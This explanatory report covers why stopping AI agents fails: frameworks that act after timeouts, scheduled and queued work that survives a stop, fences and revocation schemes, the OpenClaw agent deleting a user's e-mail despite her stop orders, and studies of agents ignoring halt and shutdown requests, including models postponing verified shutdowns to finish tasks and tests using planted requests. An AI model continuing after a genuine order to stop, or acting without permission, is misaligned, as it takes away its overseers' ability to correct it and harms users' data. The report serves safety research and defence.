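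Khan also tested three of these frameworks with a tool written in Python's asynchronous style, which regularly hands control back to the main program. The main program can cancel the tool at those points, and all three frameworks stopped it cleanly. The JavaScript version of LangGraph failed to stop even asynchronous tools, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt such work from outside. Whether Stop works can therefore depend on how the tool was written, which the person pressing the button can't see.

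This also makes "past recall" less absolute for software than for the grocery's posted vouchers. A call on a worker thread may be past recall only because the framework cannot stop it, even though the e-mail has not been sent yet.

The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. In three of them, the program reported a timeout and the tool's action took effect afterward. Two of these three, the Python version of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework, have no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan set the deadline in the surrounding program. LlamaIndex passed the test. OpenAI's framework stopped asynchronous tools cleanly and would not let developers attach a timeout to a tool it couldn't stop. This restriction is less convenient for developers, but it keeps them from relying on a timeout that wouldn't work.

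CrewAI technically meets Khan's fourth condition, because nothing happens after it reports a timeout, but only because it waits for the overdue work to finish before reporting. Khan lists this late reporting as a separate kind of failure. The correction lag would be zero if measured from the timeout report, so it has to be measured from the deadline.

### The step that runs twice

Khan's third condition concerns what happens after a pause. Suppose one part of a workflow charges a customer's card and then asks the manager to approve the delivery, which she does an hour later. Both versions of LangGraph resume by running that part again from the beginning, so the customer is charged twice. LangGraph's documentation warns that resuming works this way. LlamaIndex and the frameworks from Microsoft and OpenAI save completed work and do not repeat it.

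The second charge has a similar cause, though it isn't quite a late action because nobody had ordered the charging to stop. When the framework resumes after the pause, it starts again from the beginning of that part of the procedure and repeats everything before the pause. A developer can avoid the problem by putting the charge after the approval, or by using a payment service that detects duplicate requests.

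### How often do models trigger it?

An action can run while another waits for approval only if the two are in the same step. When a model chooses the actions, they usually share a step because the model requested several tool calls in one reply. Khan wrote ten tasks, each pairing one consequential action with harmless lookups, and ran every task 100 times on each of several models. GPT-4o requested a lookup in the same reply as the consequential action in 14 percent of the runs in which it requested that action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 percent.

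Khan then tested four live models in LangGraph on three tasks chosen to trigger the failure, with 300 runs per model. The consequential action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 and 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It took effect every time a model combined the calls, which DeepSeek's model never did.

That last result is less striking than it sounds, because Khan's test program puts the approval on one branch and the consequential action on another, and the tests without a model had already shown how LangGraph handles that arrangement. Khan says much the same. A developer who put the approval directly before the action would have been safe, as the 363 actions that waited show. The live runs show that real models sometimes make the requests that expose a badly placed approval.

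Khan recorded GPT-4o and Claude on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark written by other researchers. The models often looked up several things at once but mostly requested consequential actions one at a time. None of the 71 replies that requested a consequential action also requested a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such replies, and Claude never did.

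Whether models request actions one at a time may depend on the task, however. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both in the same reply in all 500 runs. Jobs with several actions are not unusual. The reference solutions for 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential actions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may combine calls more or less often. It seems unwise to make an approval button's reliability depend on models requesting one action at a time.

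Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and confirmed thirteen reports of related failures from other people. Six involved repeated work, five approvals that ran in parallel, and two cancelled work that did not stop. None described an action taking effect while a user was still deciding. Such cases may be rare, or users may not have noticed them. So far, there is good evidence that this failure can happen but only weak evidence that it is common.

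### A task that reports in can be stopped

To make software more reliable, developers sometimes build it on a *durable-execution engine*, which records each completed piece of work so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a well-known durable-execution engine. Temporal passed the test for repeated work because when it resumes, it looks up the recorded result instead of doing the work again. An action running alongside a paused approval still took effect, though Temporal's documentation never suggests that such an action would wait.

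A long task in Temporal can send regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that it is still running. Temporal uses the same exchange to tell the task that someone has cancelled it. Khan tested the same task with and without heartbeats. With heartbeats, the task received the cancellation and did nothing further, but without them it finished its work after the program that started it had already seen the cancellation. A task that timed out also took effect late.

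A task without heartbeats is as hard to reach as the submerged Soviet submarines were. This is a known limit, since Temporal's documentation states that cancellation requires the task's cooperation. The developer has to decide whether each task sends heartbeats, and how often. Frequent heartbeats shorten the delay in delivering a cancellation, and without any the delay can last as long as the task itself.

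### Cancellation rules in recent scaffolds

Designers of recent scaffolds have written rules for these cases. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine for coding agents that handles an interruption at four points. If the interruption comes after the model has replied but before any tool has started, the engine marks every waiting call as cancelled. If it comes just before a particular tool, the engine skips that tool. If it comes during a tool call, the engine distinguishes a user's refusal, which stays in the conversation, from an ordinary stop. If it comes before the next step, the engine clears unfinished results and ends the run.

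Two further rules in Sema Code reduce the number of late actions. First, if the model requests several calls and any of them could change something, the engine runs them all one at a time. The fourth row of the table of late e-mails shows this case, where two e-mails got out instead of four. The calls take longer this way because they can't overlap. Second, the main agent and any helper agents it has started share a single stop signal, so the user doesn't have to find and stop each one.

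Wang and colleagues' engine treats timeouts differently. When a command runs past its limit, the engine moves it to the background instead of ending it, so that a long software build isn't wasted. This is sensible for a build, but it means a command can keep acting after its time limit. Joshi accepts this if the scaffold tracks the command until it ends and Stop can still kill it.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a scaffold that makes cancellation a recorded state, so that every call that starts also has a recorded end. The scaffold passes cancellation signals to "tools that support them", so the outcome depends on how each tool's developer wrote it. It can also run independent tools in parallel, so more calls may already be running when a stop signal arrives.

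None of these designs comes with independent measurements of how well its stop works. Jin and colleagues say they did no quantitative evaluation, and Wang and colleagues report on two products built with their engine without testing each mechanism separately. Joshi wrote a 30-item checklist and assessed a scaffold against it. The scaffold met 11 items and failed 14, including the one on stopping, which suggests some caution about written rules.

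### A fence outside the framework

A *fence* is a check at the place where an effect happens, which refuses anything issued under withdrawn instructions. Khan built one, called SoundGate, as a separate program that a tool must ask for permission immediately before it acts. Each request names the run it belongs to and carries a key, an identifier that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate then goes through a fixed list:

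1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action.

SoundGate does not fix the framework's own faults. A worker thread can keep running after the user cancels, but SoundGate blocks the e-mail when the thread tries to send it. In the six-e-mail example, a fence that received the signal at 6.5 seconds would have blocked the second pair at 7 seconds, even if the scaffold could not interrupt the calls.

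Khan argues that some check of this kind is hard to avoid. If branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, the framework can make every action in the step wait for the approval, but this loses the speed of working in parallel. Otherwise, it can let some actions through without waiting, or have something check each action at the moment it takes effect. The check could be part of the framework, but Khan put it outside so that a company using several frameworks doesn't have to wait for each framework's developer to fix the problem.

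With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs produced an action during the pause, and SoundGate blocked the failures Khan had found in each of the six frameworks. It also let legitimate work through in twenty τ-bench tasks with automatic approval, releasing all twenty changes the agent requested and adding a median delay of about a millisecond to each. That is a small sample, and Khan was testing his own invention. While building it, he fixed an error that could have released the same action twice, so a fence needs careful testing too.

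This works only if every action passes through the fence. Connecting a tool takes only about twenty lines of code, but somebody has to find every tool that can change anything. A missed tool runs unchecked and without warning. Khan's solution is to have the operating system block all network traffic except to SoundGate, so that a missed tool fails with an error the first time anyone uses it. Tools that act by changing shared files need further restrictions.

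If SoundGate stops working, the tools connected to it can't act at all, which Khan considers the right choice for actions that nobody can undo. SoundGate also can't recall an e-mail that it has already released. And if the software makes a new key each time it repeats an action, SoundGate will treat the repeat as a new action and let it through.

A cancellation in SoundGate also covers only the run it names, so any job the run has scheduled may still start later as a new run that nobody has cancelled.

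## Scheduled jobs, queued messages and permissions that survive the stopped process

The grocery's Monday order doesn't depend on the run that scheduled it, so it will go out even if that run finishes, crashes or stops at the manager's command. A signal can stop a tool call in progress if it reaches the running program in time. Scheduled work is harder to stop because the program that created it may have ended and the one that will carry it out may not have started.

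### How work leaves the process that started it

An agent can also put a message in a *durable queue*, which keeps messages on disk until another program collects them. It can register a *callback*, a request for an outside service to contact a program when an event occurs, such as a payment clearing. It can hand part of its task to a helper agent on another machine and give the helper a *credential*, such as a digital token, that lets it act on the manager's behalf. Developers use these methods so that work isn't lost when the program that started it stops. A wholesaler, for example, needs a queue that keeps its orders even if the sender's computer crashes.

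Problems arise when circumstances change after an agent has handed off work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that prepares a report, has it reviewed and sends it to an approved recipient. If someone withdraws the approval while the report is in a queue, the report should no longer be sent, but a check made when the assistant queued it would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a helper agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan.

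### A scheduler with several ways to stop it

The coding agent Claude Code has a scheduler that can repeat a prompt, for example to check every ten minutes whether a long software build has finished. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, these tasks belong to a session, which is one continuing conversation with the agent. The user can set a fixed interval or use self-paced mode, in which Claude chooses a delay of one minute to one hour after each round. The scheduler checks for due tasks every second but starts them only between turns.

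How to stop a task depends on how the user created it and where it runs.

| What the user does | What happens to the scheduled work |
|---|---|
| Presses Esc while a self-paced loop is waiting | The loop ends; tasks that the user scheduled by asking Claude directly remain |
| Presses Ctrl+C twice at an empty prompt in a background session | The user disconnects, but a waiting self-paced loop continues on schedule |
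| Closes the terminal without moving the session to the background | The session's tasks stop running; resuming the session restores unexpired ones, except self-paced loops |
| Asks Claude to cancel a task, or gives its ID | That task ends and the others remain |
| Disables the scheduler in the settings | All session tasks stop running |
| Turns off the computer | Local tasks can't run, but cloud tasks continue |

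Closing the terminal is probably the easiest of these to misjudge. A user who closes it on Friday sees her hourly task stop. If she resumes the same conversation on Monday to ask about something else, the scheduler also restores the task, but it doesn't make up the missed runs.

A user may also mistake a delayed task for a cancelled one. Claude Code delays most recurring tasks by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of thirty minutes, so that many users' tasks do not start at the same moment. A daily task set for nine o'clock may therefore start at half past, and a user who sees nothing happen at nine may believe she has cancelled it.

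Anthropic limits how long a forgotten task can run. After seven days, a recurring session task runs one last time and deletes itself. In a session that stays open, an hourly task could still run about 168 times, and one set for every ten minutes about 1,008 times. But the rule puts an upper limit on the lag of an uncovered procedure, which normally has none.

The same rule makes session tasks unsuitable for a weekly order to a wholesaler. The manager would want a cloud task, which runs on Anthropic's servers and keeps working when her computer is off, so she can't stop it by unplugging the machine. Restarting the software may not stop a scheduled job either. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)* describes an agent product that saves its scheduled jobs to disk so that they survive a restart. The scheduler also runs outside the model, so a job does not depend on the model's memory.

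Each method of stopping an agent covers only certain tasks, just as the orders of October 1962 did not cover the sampling flights, so the tasks that keep running are not a malfunction. Users can read the documentation to find out which tasks each method stops, but they will have more difficulty finding out what has happened to work that has passed to another company's computers.

### Three true reports and a late delivery

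Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang study that problem in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published in September 2026. They ask what someone must know before concluding that a stopped agent can have no further effects. A person who shuts down an agent typically sees three signs that it has stopped: the task service acknowledges the cancellation, the issuer of the agent's token revokes it, and the agent's process exits. Zhu and Wang use an example to show that all three can happen while the agent's work continues.

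In the example, a program on a remote machine works for two separate clients. Suppose the program belongs to the wholesaler, and the clients are the grocery and a café next door. At 8:50 the grocery's agent reserves twelve cartons of oat milk and queues a message asking the wholesaler's program to turn the reservation into an order. At 9:00 the manager cancels the task, and the service acknowledges the cancellation. She has the token revoked at 9:01, and the agent's process exits at 9:02. At 9:10 the wholesaler's program reaches the message and places the order.

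Each report was accurate. The acknowledgement covered only one service's attempt to cancel. Two widely used agent protocols, MCP and A2A, promise no more than that, which is reasonable because the remote work may already be impossible to stop or undo. The revocation meant that the issuer would no longer honor the token, but the queue had accepted the message while the token was still valid, and the wholesaler's program had no reason to ask for it again. The exit meant that one process had ended, but nobody had notified the queue.

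The manager could ask the wholesaler to shut the program down, but this would also cancel the café's valid order. If the program keeps running for the café, though, it might still use the authority the grocery has withdrawn. Zhu and Wang compare this to laundering. Their remedy has to stop everything that depends on the grocery's authority without stopping anything that depends only on the café's.

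### Retiring an authority everywhere it can act

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure with four main steps:

1. Retire the old authority. A central ledger gives each authority a version number. To shut one down, the ledger raises the number, and nobody can issue or extend permissions under the old version again. In the same operation it fixes a list of the places where effects can occur and a list of the messages already sent under the old version.
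2. Put a fence against the old version at every place where effects can occur.
3. Account for every message in transit. Each message has its own identifier, and it needs exactly one recorded outcome: the receiver accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
4. Collect a signed report from each place and combine the reports into a verdict.

Work already under way can continue after the authority is retired, because the fences go up later, each at its own time. If the ledger retires the grocery's authority at 9:00 and the wholesaler's fence goes up at 9:03, an order that the wholesaler accepts at 9:02 stands, and the wholesaler must issue a receipt showing that the order came before the fence. The fence blocks an order that arrives at 9:10. The wholesaler's own log is the only record used to establish which came first, so nobody has to compare the clocks of two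 companies. The remaining correction lag runs from retirement to the last fence, and the receipts show what happened during it.

Messages in transit need separate treatment because they can be invisible to everyone. Suppose one company reports that it has nothing waiting to go out and a moment later sends a message. The company at the other end reports that nothing has come in, and a moment later the message arrives. Both reports were true when the companies made them, and somebody who put them together would conclude that no work was left. The procedure therefore requires three sets of identifiers to match exactly:

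messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages with a final outcome

Comparing totals would not be enough. If one message got lost and another arrived twice, the totals would still agree.

The café's order survives because it never relied on the grocery's authority. Some work, such as a delivery that both clients approved independently, could rely on either client's authority. The system can transfer this work to the café's authority, but only with a new authorization and only for the same remaining operation. If the delivery needed both approvals, it has to stop.

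### Three possible verdicts

The combined reports lead to one of three verdicts. *Quiescent* means the retired authority can cause no further effect at any listed place, and a receipt accounts for everything that got in before the fences. *Not-Quiescent* means the reports identify something still live, such as an open task or an unanswered message. *Indeterminate* means the reports are not enough to decide between the two, perhaps because a service didn't reply or has no fence. Known live work takes priority over missing information, so one open task is enough for Not-Quiescent even if half the reports never arrive.

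Waiting never turns the other two verdicts into Quiescent. An hour without activity doesn't rule out later activity, although people commonly assume it does. Zhu and Wang argue that two remote services can look identical from outside while only one still holds a job that will run later. If a service offers no way to inspect it, fence it off or rely on an expiry date, no observer can tell the two apart, however long or carefully they look.

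Even Quiescent, the best verdict, doesn't mean that every program has stopped, that the task is complete, or that anyone has reversed what happened before the fences were in place. If the wholesaler had accepted the order at 9:02, the manager could receive a Quiescent verdict and still get twelve cartons of oat milk.

### What the fence added in the tests

Zhu and Wang wrote a working version and ran it through seventeen cases. In the cases most relevant here, the test intervened only after a separate process had confirmed that it had scheduled an effect. The process then received a cancellation, acknowledged it, and presented the effect anyway. The order of events was the same in each of these runs, so they differed only in what else the test had done.

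Two runs relied on cancellation alone, and the effect occurred in both. In one run, the ledger had also retired the old authority, but the effect was already scheduled and needed no new permission. Two runs added a fence, which blocked the effect both times. A fence also worked after the test restarted the ledger, and when a process tried to act on a copy of the ledger it had opened before the shutdown.

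All seventeen cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand. They also wrote a separate checking program, which agreed with every result and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. But the five main runs only tested a program against its own designers' expectations, and they do not measure how often real systems leave work behind. The effects were harmless entries in a file on one computer. The tests used no real queue, token issuer or agent protocol, and Zhu and Wang did not run token revocation or process exit as comparisons.

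That last gap does little to weaken the claim that three true reports don't prove a complete stop. The claim needs only one possible sequence in which the reports are true and the effect still follows, and the queue example is one. The runs show more specifically that withdrawing permission centrally was not enough to prevent the effect until the place where it occurred refused it.

For the guarantee to hold, a company would need a complete list of the places where effects can occur, and services that install their fences and report accurately. Outside providers would have to cooperate, and many will have no reason to. If one of their services stays unreachable, the verdict may never become Quiescent. Zhu and Wang accept this to avoid ever declaring a false stop, but a manager who gets Indeterminate every time will probably learn to ignore it.

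### Permissions that run out

It would be simpler to issue permissions that end by themselves. If the agent's token lasts sixty seconds, nobody has to reach every program that holds a copy, because within a minute all the copies are useless. This worked well enough for people, who do little in a minute. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, points out that an agent can do a great deal. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, gives the greatest possible number of late actions as a simple product:

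late actions = actions per second × lifetime of the permission in seconds

In the worst case, someone withdraws a sixty-second permission just after it is granted, and it keeps working until it expires. In that time, an agent making 100 requests per second could make 6,000 more, compared with 60 for a person making one per second.

Parakhin's alternative is to limit how many actions an agent can take with each permission, say to fifty. After the fiftieth, the agent has to request a new permission, and the issuer, which has a record of the withdrawal, refuses. If the agent had taken twenty actions before the withdrawal, it can still take thirty more. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it.

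The arithmetic also shows a weakness of the use limit when the agent is slow.

| Speed of the agent | Late actions, 60-second permission | Late actions, 50-use permission | Time to use up 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per hour | At most 1 | Up to 50 | About two days |
| 1 per second | Up to 60 | Up to 50 | 50 seconds |
| 100 per second | Up to 6,000 | Up to 50 | Half a second |
| 10,000 per second | Up to 600,000 | Up to 50 | 5 milliseconds |

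The time limit caps the correction lag, and the use limit caps the number of late actions. The grocery's agent, which sends one order a week, could keep ordering for almost a year on a fifty-use permission. A permission can have both limits and expire when it reaches either one.

Parakhin tested the idea only in simulation, with up to ten agents. With one agent performing 100 actions per unit of time, the results matched the formulas exactly. A permission with a lifetime of 60 units allowed 6,000 late actions, and one limited to 50 uses allowed 50. Direct notice of the withdrawal allowed 500, because it took five units to arrive. In a banking simulation with much slower agents, use limits had no advantage. They allowed an average of 32 late actions, compared with 30 for expiry by time and 15 for direct notice. A third simulation produced the largest ratio, with about 2,951 late actions under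 expiry by time and 16 under use limits, but the permission's lifetime was ten times as long as the simulation, so it never expired.

One drawback of use limits is that the agent must keep requesting new permissions. Parakhin estimates that a limit of fifty adds an extra check to 2 percent of actions and a limit of ten adds one to 10 percent. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so five helper agents with fifty uses each could perform 250 late actions in total. It also doesn't account for how much harm each action does, so an agent could delete the customer database with its first use and still be within its limit.

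Neither kind of limit is enough to stop the queue in the earlier example, because creating a weekly schedule uses a permission only once, and the schedule can keep producing orders long after the permission expires. These limits help only if each scheduled run has to present a valid permission when it acts.

### Withdrawing permission before the old work has ended

A similar problem occurs inside the servers that run language models. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to change a program's interface and then, while the model is working, tells it to leave the interface alone. The scaffold aborts the old request and submits a new one. But the server may already have produced text for the old plan, which can still be in a buffer waiting to be sent to the user.

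Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured this at NVIDIA using vLLM, a common program for running models. Over 18 aborted requests, a total of 170 tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) from the old plan arrived after the abort, which is about nine per request, or perhaps half a sentence. Such interruptions are common. A one-month record of coding-agent use contained 751 cases in which a new task followed an aborted turn.

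A scheme called *versioned execution* gives every attempt at a task a version number. When the user changes the plan, the server first raises the number, and from then on the old version may not publish anything. The server checks the number at several points, the last when it hands text to the receiving program. The old computation may keep running for a while, but it can no longer affect anyone. With this scheme, none of the old text was published.

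The server also keeps work that both plans can use. If the model has already processed the program's files, the new attempt can start from there, provided the old one can no longer change the stored results. In paired tests, the combination of stopping the old work early and reusing the shared work cut the wait for the first new text by a median of 17 percent. The checks slowed ordinary text generation by about 1 percent.

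The difference was much larger when interruptions came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed only the timing of interruptions from the busiest two minutes in the record, which had 24 changes of plan. The ordinary server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With versioned execution, the server delivered no obsolete tokens and all nine final plans produced output. NVIDIA was testing its own design, and the replay used an artificial prompt in place of the users' work.

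Versioned execution stops the old work's effects before the work itself ends, whereas an ordinary abort tries to end the work and relies on its effects ending with it. Versioned execution works so well partly because the server controls every channel through which text can leave. The scaffold remains responsible for outside actions such as e-mails and orders, which go through channels that other people control.

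### Stopping things in the right order

When work is spread across several programs, the order in which operators stop them can matter as much as the speed. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that starts a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from an agent. Engineers use this design so that, for example, a backup takes over when the main system fails. But if an operator stops the agent before stopping that program, the program will start the task the operator wanted to prevent.

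Lu, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes a *coordinated shutdown* for tests of powerful models, in which developers may deliberately relax some safeguards to see what an agent does. While the agents work, the test environment records every task they start, delegate or schedule, and the permissions each task uses. To stop the agents, a controller uses this record to first disable anything that the stop would trigger. If a service has to keep running, a trusted replacement takes over before the agent stops. The controller also cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules, revokes access, and removes saved instructions that could restart the work.

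A separate verifier then checks for processes still running, tasks still waiting and permissions still valid. This check comes after the stop because it should not delay an urgent one. Lu wants both the records and the verifier's criteria to be inaccessible to the agents, since an agent that could edit its own task list could remove a task from it.

Lu proposes this design but reports no tests of it. The design can't undo an effect that has already reached another organization, and it depends on the record just as the four-step procedure depends on its list of places. When the record is incomplete, the people in charge can stop only the tasks they know about, or they can shut down everything nearby and interrupt work unrelated to the agent. Even that shutdown won't stop a weekly order the agent set up on an outside company's website if nobody recorded the agent's account there.

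## Telling the model to stop: whether the message is read and whether it is followed

In February 2026, an AI agent started deleting e-mail that belonged to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. She knew which agent it was and which computer it was running on, but she couldn't stop it from her phone. She had connected her e-mail to OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions through chat apps, and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her posts about it on his weblog.

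At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterward that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

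Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of e-mails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it attempted to delete them. The correction lag was at least two minutes, from the director's first order at 6:01 to her last at 6:03, plus the time she took to reach the computer.

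### Why the agent started and why it didn't stop

Yue blamed *compaction*. When a conversation grows longer than the model can process at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost. In a reply quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she said the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. That fits her explanation, since a small inbox would be less likely to exceed the model's limit.

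Nobody has published the summary, so the explanation is Yue's inference, though a plausible one. The agent later wrote to her, "I violated it", but this adds little evidence because she had just described what it had done, and models readily agree with such descriptions.

Compaction can explain why the agent began deleting, but it does not explain well why three orders to stop had no effect. Those orders were the newest messages in the conversation, so summarizing the older part would not have removed them. The other proposed explanation, which OpenClaw's documentation supports, is that chat messages did not interrupt the agent while it was working.

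According to OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (January 3, 2026), the software by default held a message that arrived during a run until the run ended, then combined it with any other waiting messages and gave them to the model in a new turn. If Yue had kept the default, the model would have received her orders only after it had finished clearing the inbox. The chat app would also have shown the typing indicator as soon as each message joined the queue, so she could easily have thought the agent was reading it.

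OpenClaw told users in *docs(faq): add stop/cancel task + Codex subscription auth sections* to send a separate command, /stop, which aborts a run immediately. Yue gave her orders in ordinary English instead. Version 2026.2.24, which OpenClaw dates February 25, two days after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a run, and allowed punctuation after them (OpenClaw, 2026). The current OpenClaw help page also lists "stop don't do anything". All three of her orders would now abort a run, which suggests that none of them did at the time.

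Yue has not said which queue setting she used, and there is no public log. If she had switched to the "steer" setting, the software would have passed her messages to the model between tool calls, and the model would have kept deleting after receiving them. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for the silence after all three orders is that they were waiting in the queue. The failure to stop was therefore probably a delivery delay. The loss of her order to wait was a different problem, because that order had been in force from the beginning.

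### What OpenClaw does with a message now

OpenClaw has since made steering the default, according to its *Command queue*. A message that arrives during a run now normally reaches the model before its next decision, but any tool already running finishes first. If the model has requested several tool calls to run one after another, the software can skip those it has not started, but calls run in parallel all go ahead.

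OpenClaw's *Steering queue* warns that a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped. Stop commands are handled separately, and the system reports whether the run ended. A stop command is recognized only if it is the whole message, so "please stop" aborts a run, but "please stop, you're deleting my e-mail" is an ordinary message that the model has to interpret.

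A program that looks for exact phrases will act on them whatever the model is doing, but it can't recognize an order that nobody put on its list. A model can understand almost any wording, but only after it receives the message, and even then it may not obey. A frightened user is unlikely to remember which words work in which system, so a visible stop button is safer than relying on either one.

### Three ways for an order to fail at the model

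The grocery manager's instruction to leave out the oat milk can fail in three ways. The model may miss it because it is still in the queue or buried in a long report that the model uses only for stock figures. The model may acknowledge it and finish the original order anyway, much as Allison thought the Navy had done with the blockade line. Or the model may follow it only in part, for example by removing oat milk from the text of its e-mail but not from the attached order form.

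When a model doesn't comply, its explanation is just more text it generated and may not describe what caused the action.

### A halt in the middle of a health check

Thamilvendhan Munirathinam's *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether AI agents notice an order to halt and whether they obey it. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's health by looking up its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and then write a summary. After the first or second command, Munirathinam sent a notice telling any automated agent to stop issuing commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

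In 20 runs the halt notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and in another 20 it arrived as a message in the conversation. None of the 40 agents stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the health check. In another 20 runs without a halt notice, every agent completed the task.

All 20 agents that received the order to stop in the conversation acknowledged it, but none of the 20 that received it in a command's output did. The agents that acknowledged it typically still finished the check and wrote the summary before noting that someone had asked them to stop.

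The 20 silent runs are harder to interpret. The halt was in the model's input, so the scaffold had delivered it. Munirathinam checked only whether the agent's final message mentioned it, and an agent could have processed the halt without doing so. A model also has good reason to disregard orders that appear in a command's output, since anyone who can edit a file on the server could put one there.

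The same models behaved very differently when the order came before the task. In a related experiment, agents connecting to a server saw a banner that prohibited automated access. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. The banner's wording also differed from the halt's, but the contrast suggests that an unfinished task makes an order less effective.

The 0 out of 40 result does not hold for every model. Munirathinam repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and put the halt in the command output after the second command. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs and acknowledged the halt in 19, so in at least three runs it acknowledged the halt but continued. GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of its 20 runs.

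Munirathinam then had the scaffold, rather than the model, decide when to stop. It scanned every tool result for the halt's fixed opening words and ended the run when it found them. This check stopped all 120 runs that contained a halt, across six models, and none of the 60 runs without one. As Munirathinam says, the design guaranteed a perfect score, so the test shows mainly that the program had no faults. When the same six models had to stop by themselves, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, or 23 percent. Gemini accounted for 20 of the 28. None of the other five models stopped more than 5 times in 20, including Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer than the rest.

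The health check's commands only read information, so an agent that finished it did no harm. The result is therefore weaker evidence of what the same models would do while deleting an inbox. Continuing after an order to stop is still a bad habit, because the person who gives the order may know of a danger that the agent doesn't.

### Newer models mostly stop

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o several times. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 2026 models. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at some point, added a request to shut down, and observed what a model did next. The recordings came from two sets of test problems, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line jobs), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

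The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to find out whether its operator had sent it. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests, using 50 recordings from each of three sources, six versions of the request, ten positions in each recording and seven models.

The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of the tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. The overall rate was about 2 percent, but it varied widely between models. The table gives each model's rate and the number of planted requests (explained below) that stopped it.

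| Model | Terminal-Bench, signature check available | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | SWE-chat, signature check available | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
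| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

Even without a signature check, GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply in only 3.7 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests, while GPT-4o never stopped in Munirathinam's tests. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different tasks, and Biyani and colleagues gave their models a defined way to stop. But these differences in setup seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

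Biyani and colleagues planted some shutdown requests in files or database results that the agent would read during its task. An agent should not stop for these, because they could come from anyone. Gemini stopped for most of them, and Fable 5 stopped for only one. Fable 5 also kept working in nearly a quarter of the Terminal-Bench tests when nothing showed who had sent the request, but it never did so when it could check the sender. Some apparent disobedience is therefore probably caution about a doubtful order. An operator who wants an agent to obey real orders and ignore false ones has to give it a way to tell them apart.

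### When the order is genuine and the agent continues

Some models continued even after the signature check had confirmed the order. These cases made up 60.8 percent of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1 percent on SWE-bench and 11.4 percent on Terminal-Bench. Given the failure rates, that is about 1 in 200 of all tests. They are the clearest cases of a model receiving an order and not following it, because a slow queue or a doubtful sender can't explain them.

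Biyani and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons that agents gave for continuing. On SWE-chat, agents put the task first in 25.8 percent of the classified failures and described it as nearly finished in 8 percent. On SWE-bench the figures were 12 and 14.4 percent, though agents gave no reason in about half of the failures there. In one case Kimi confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because its repair was "complete and unsubmitted".

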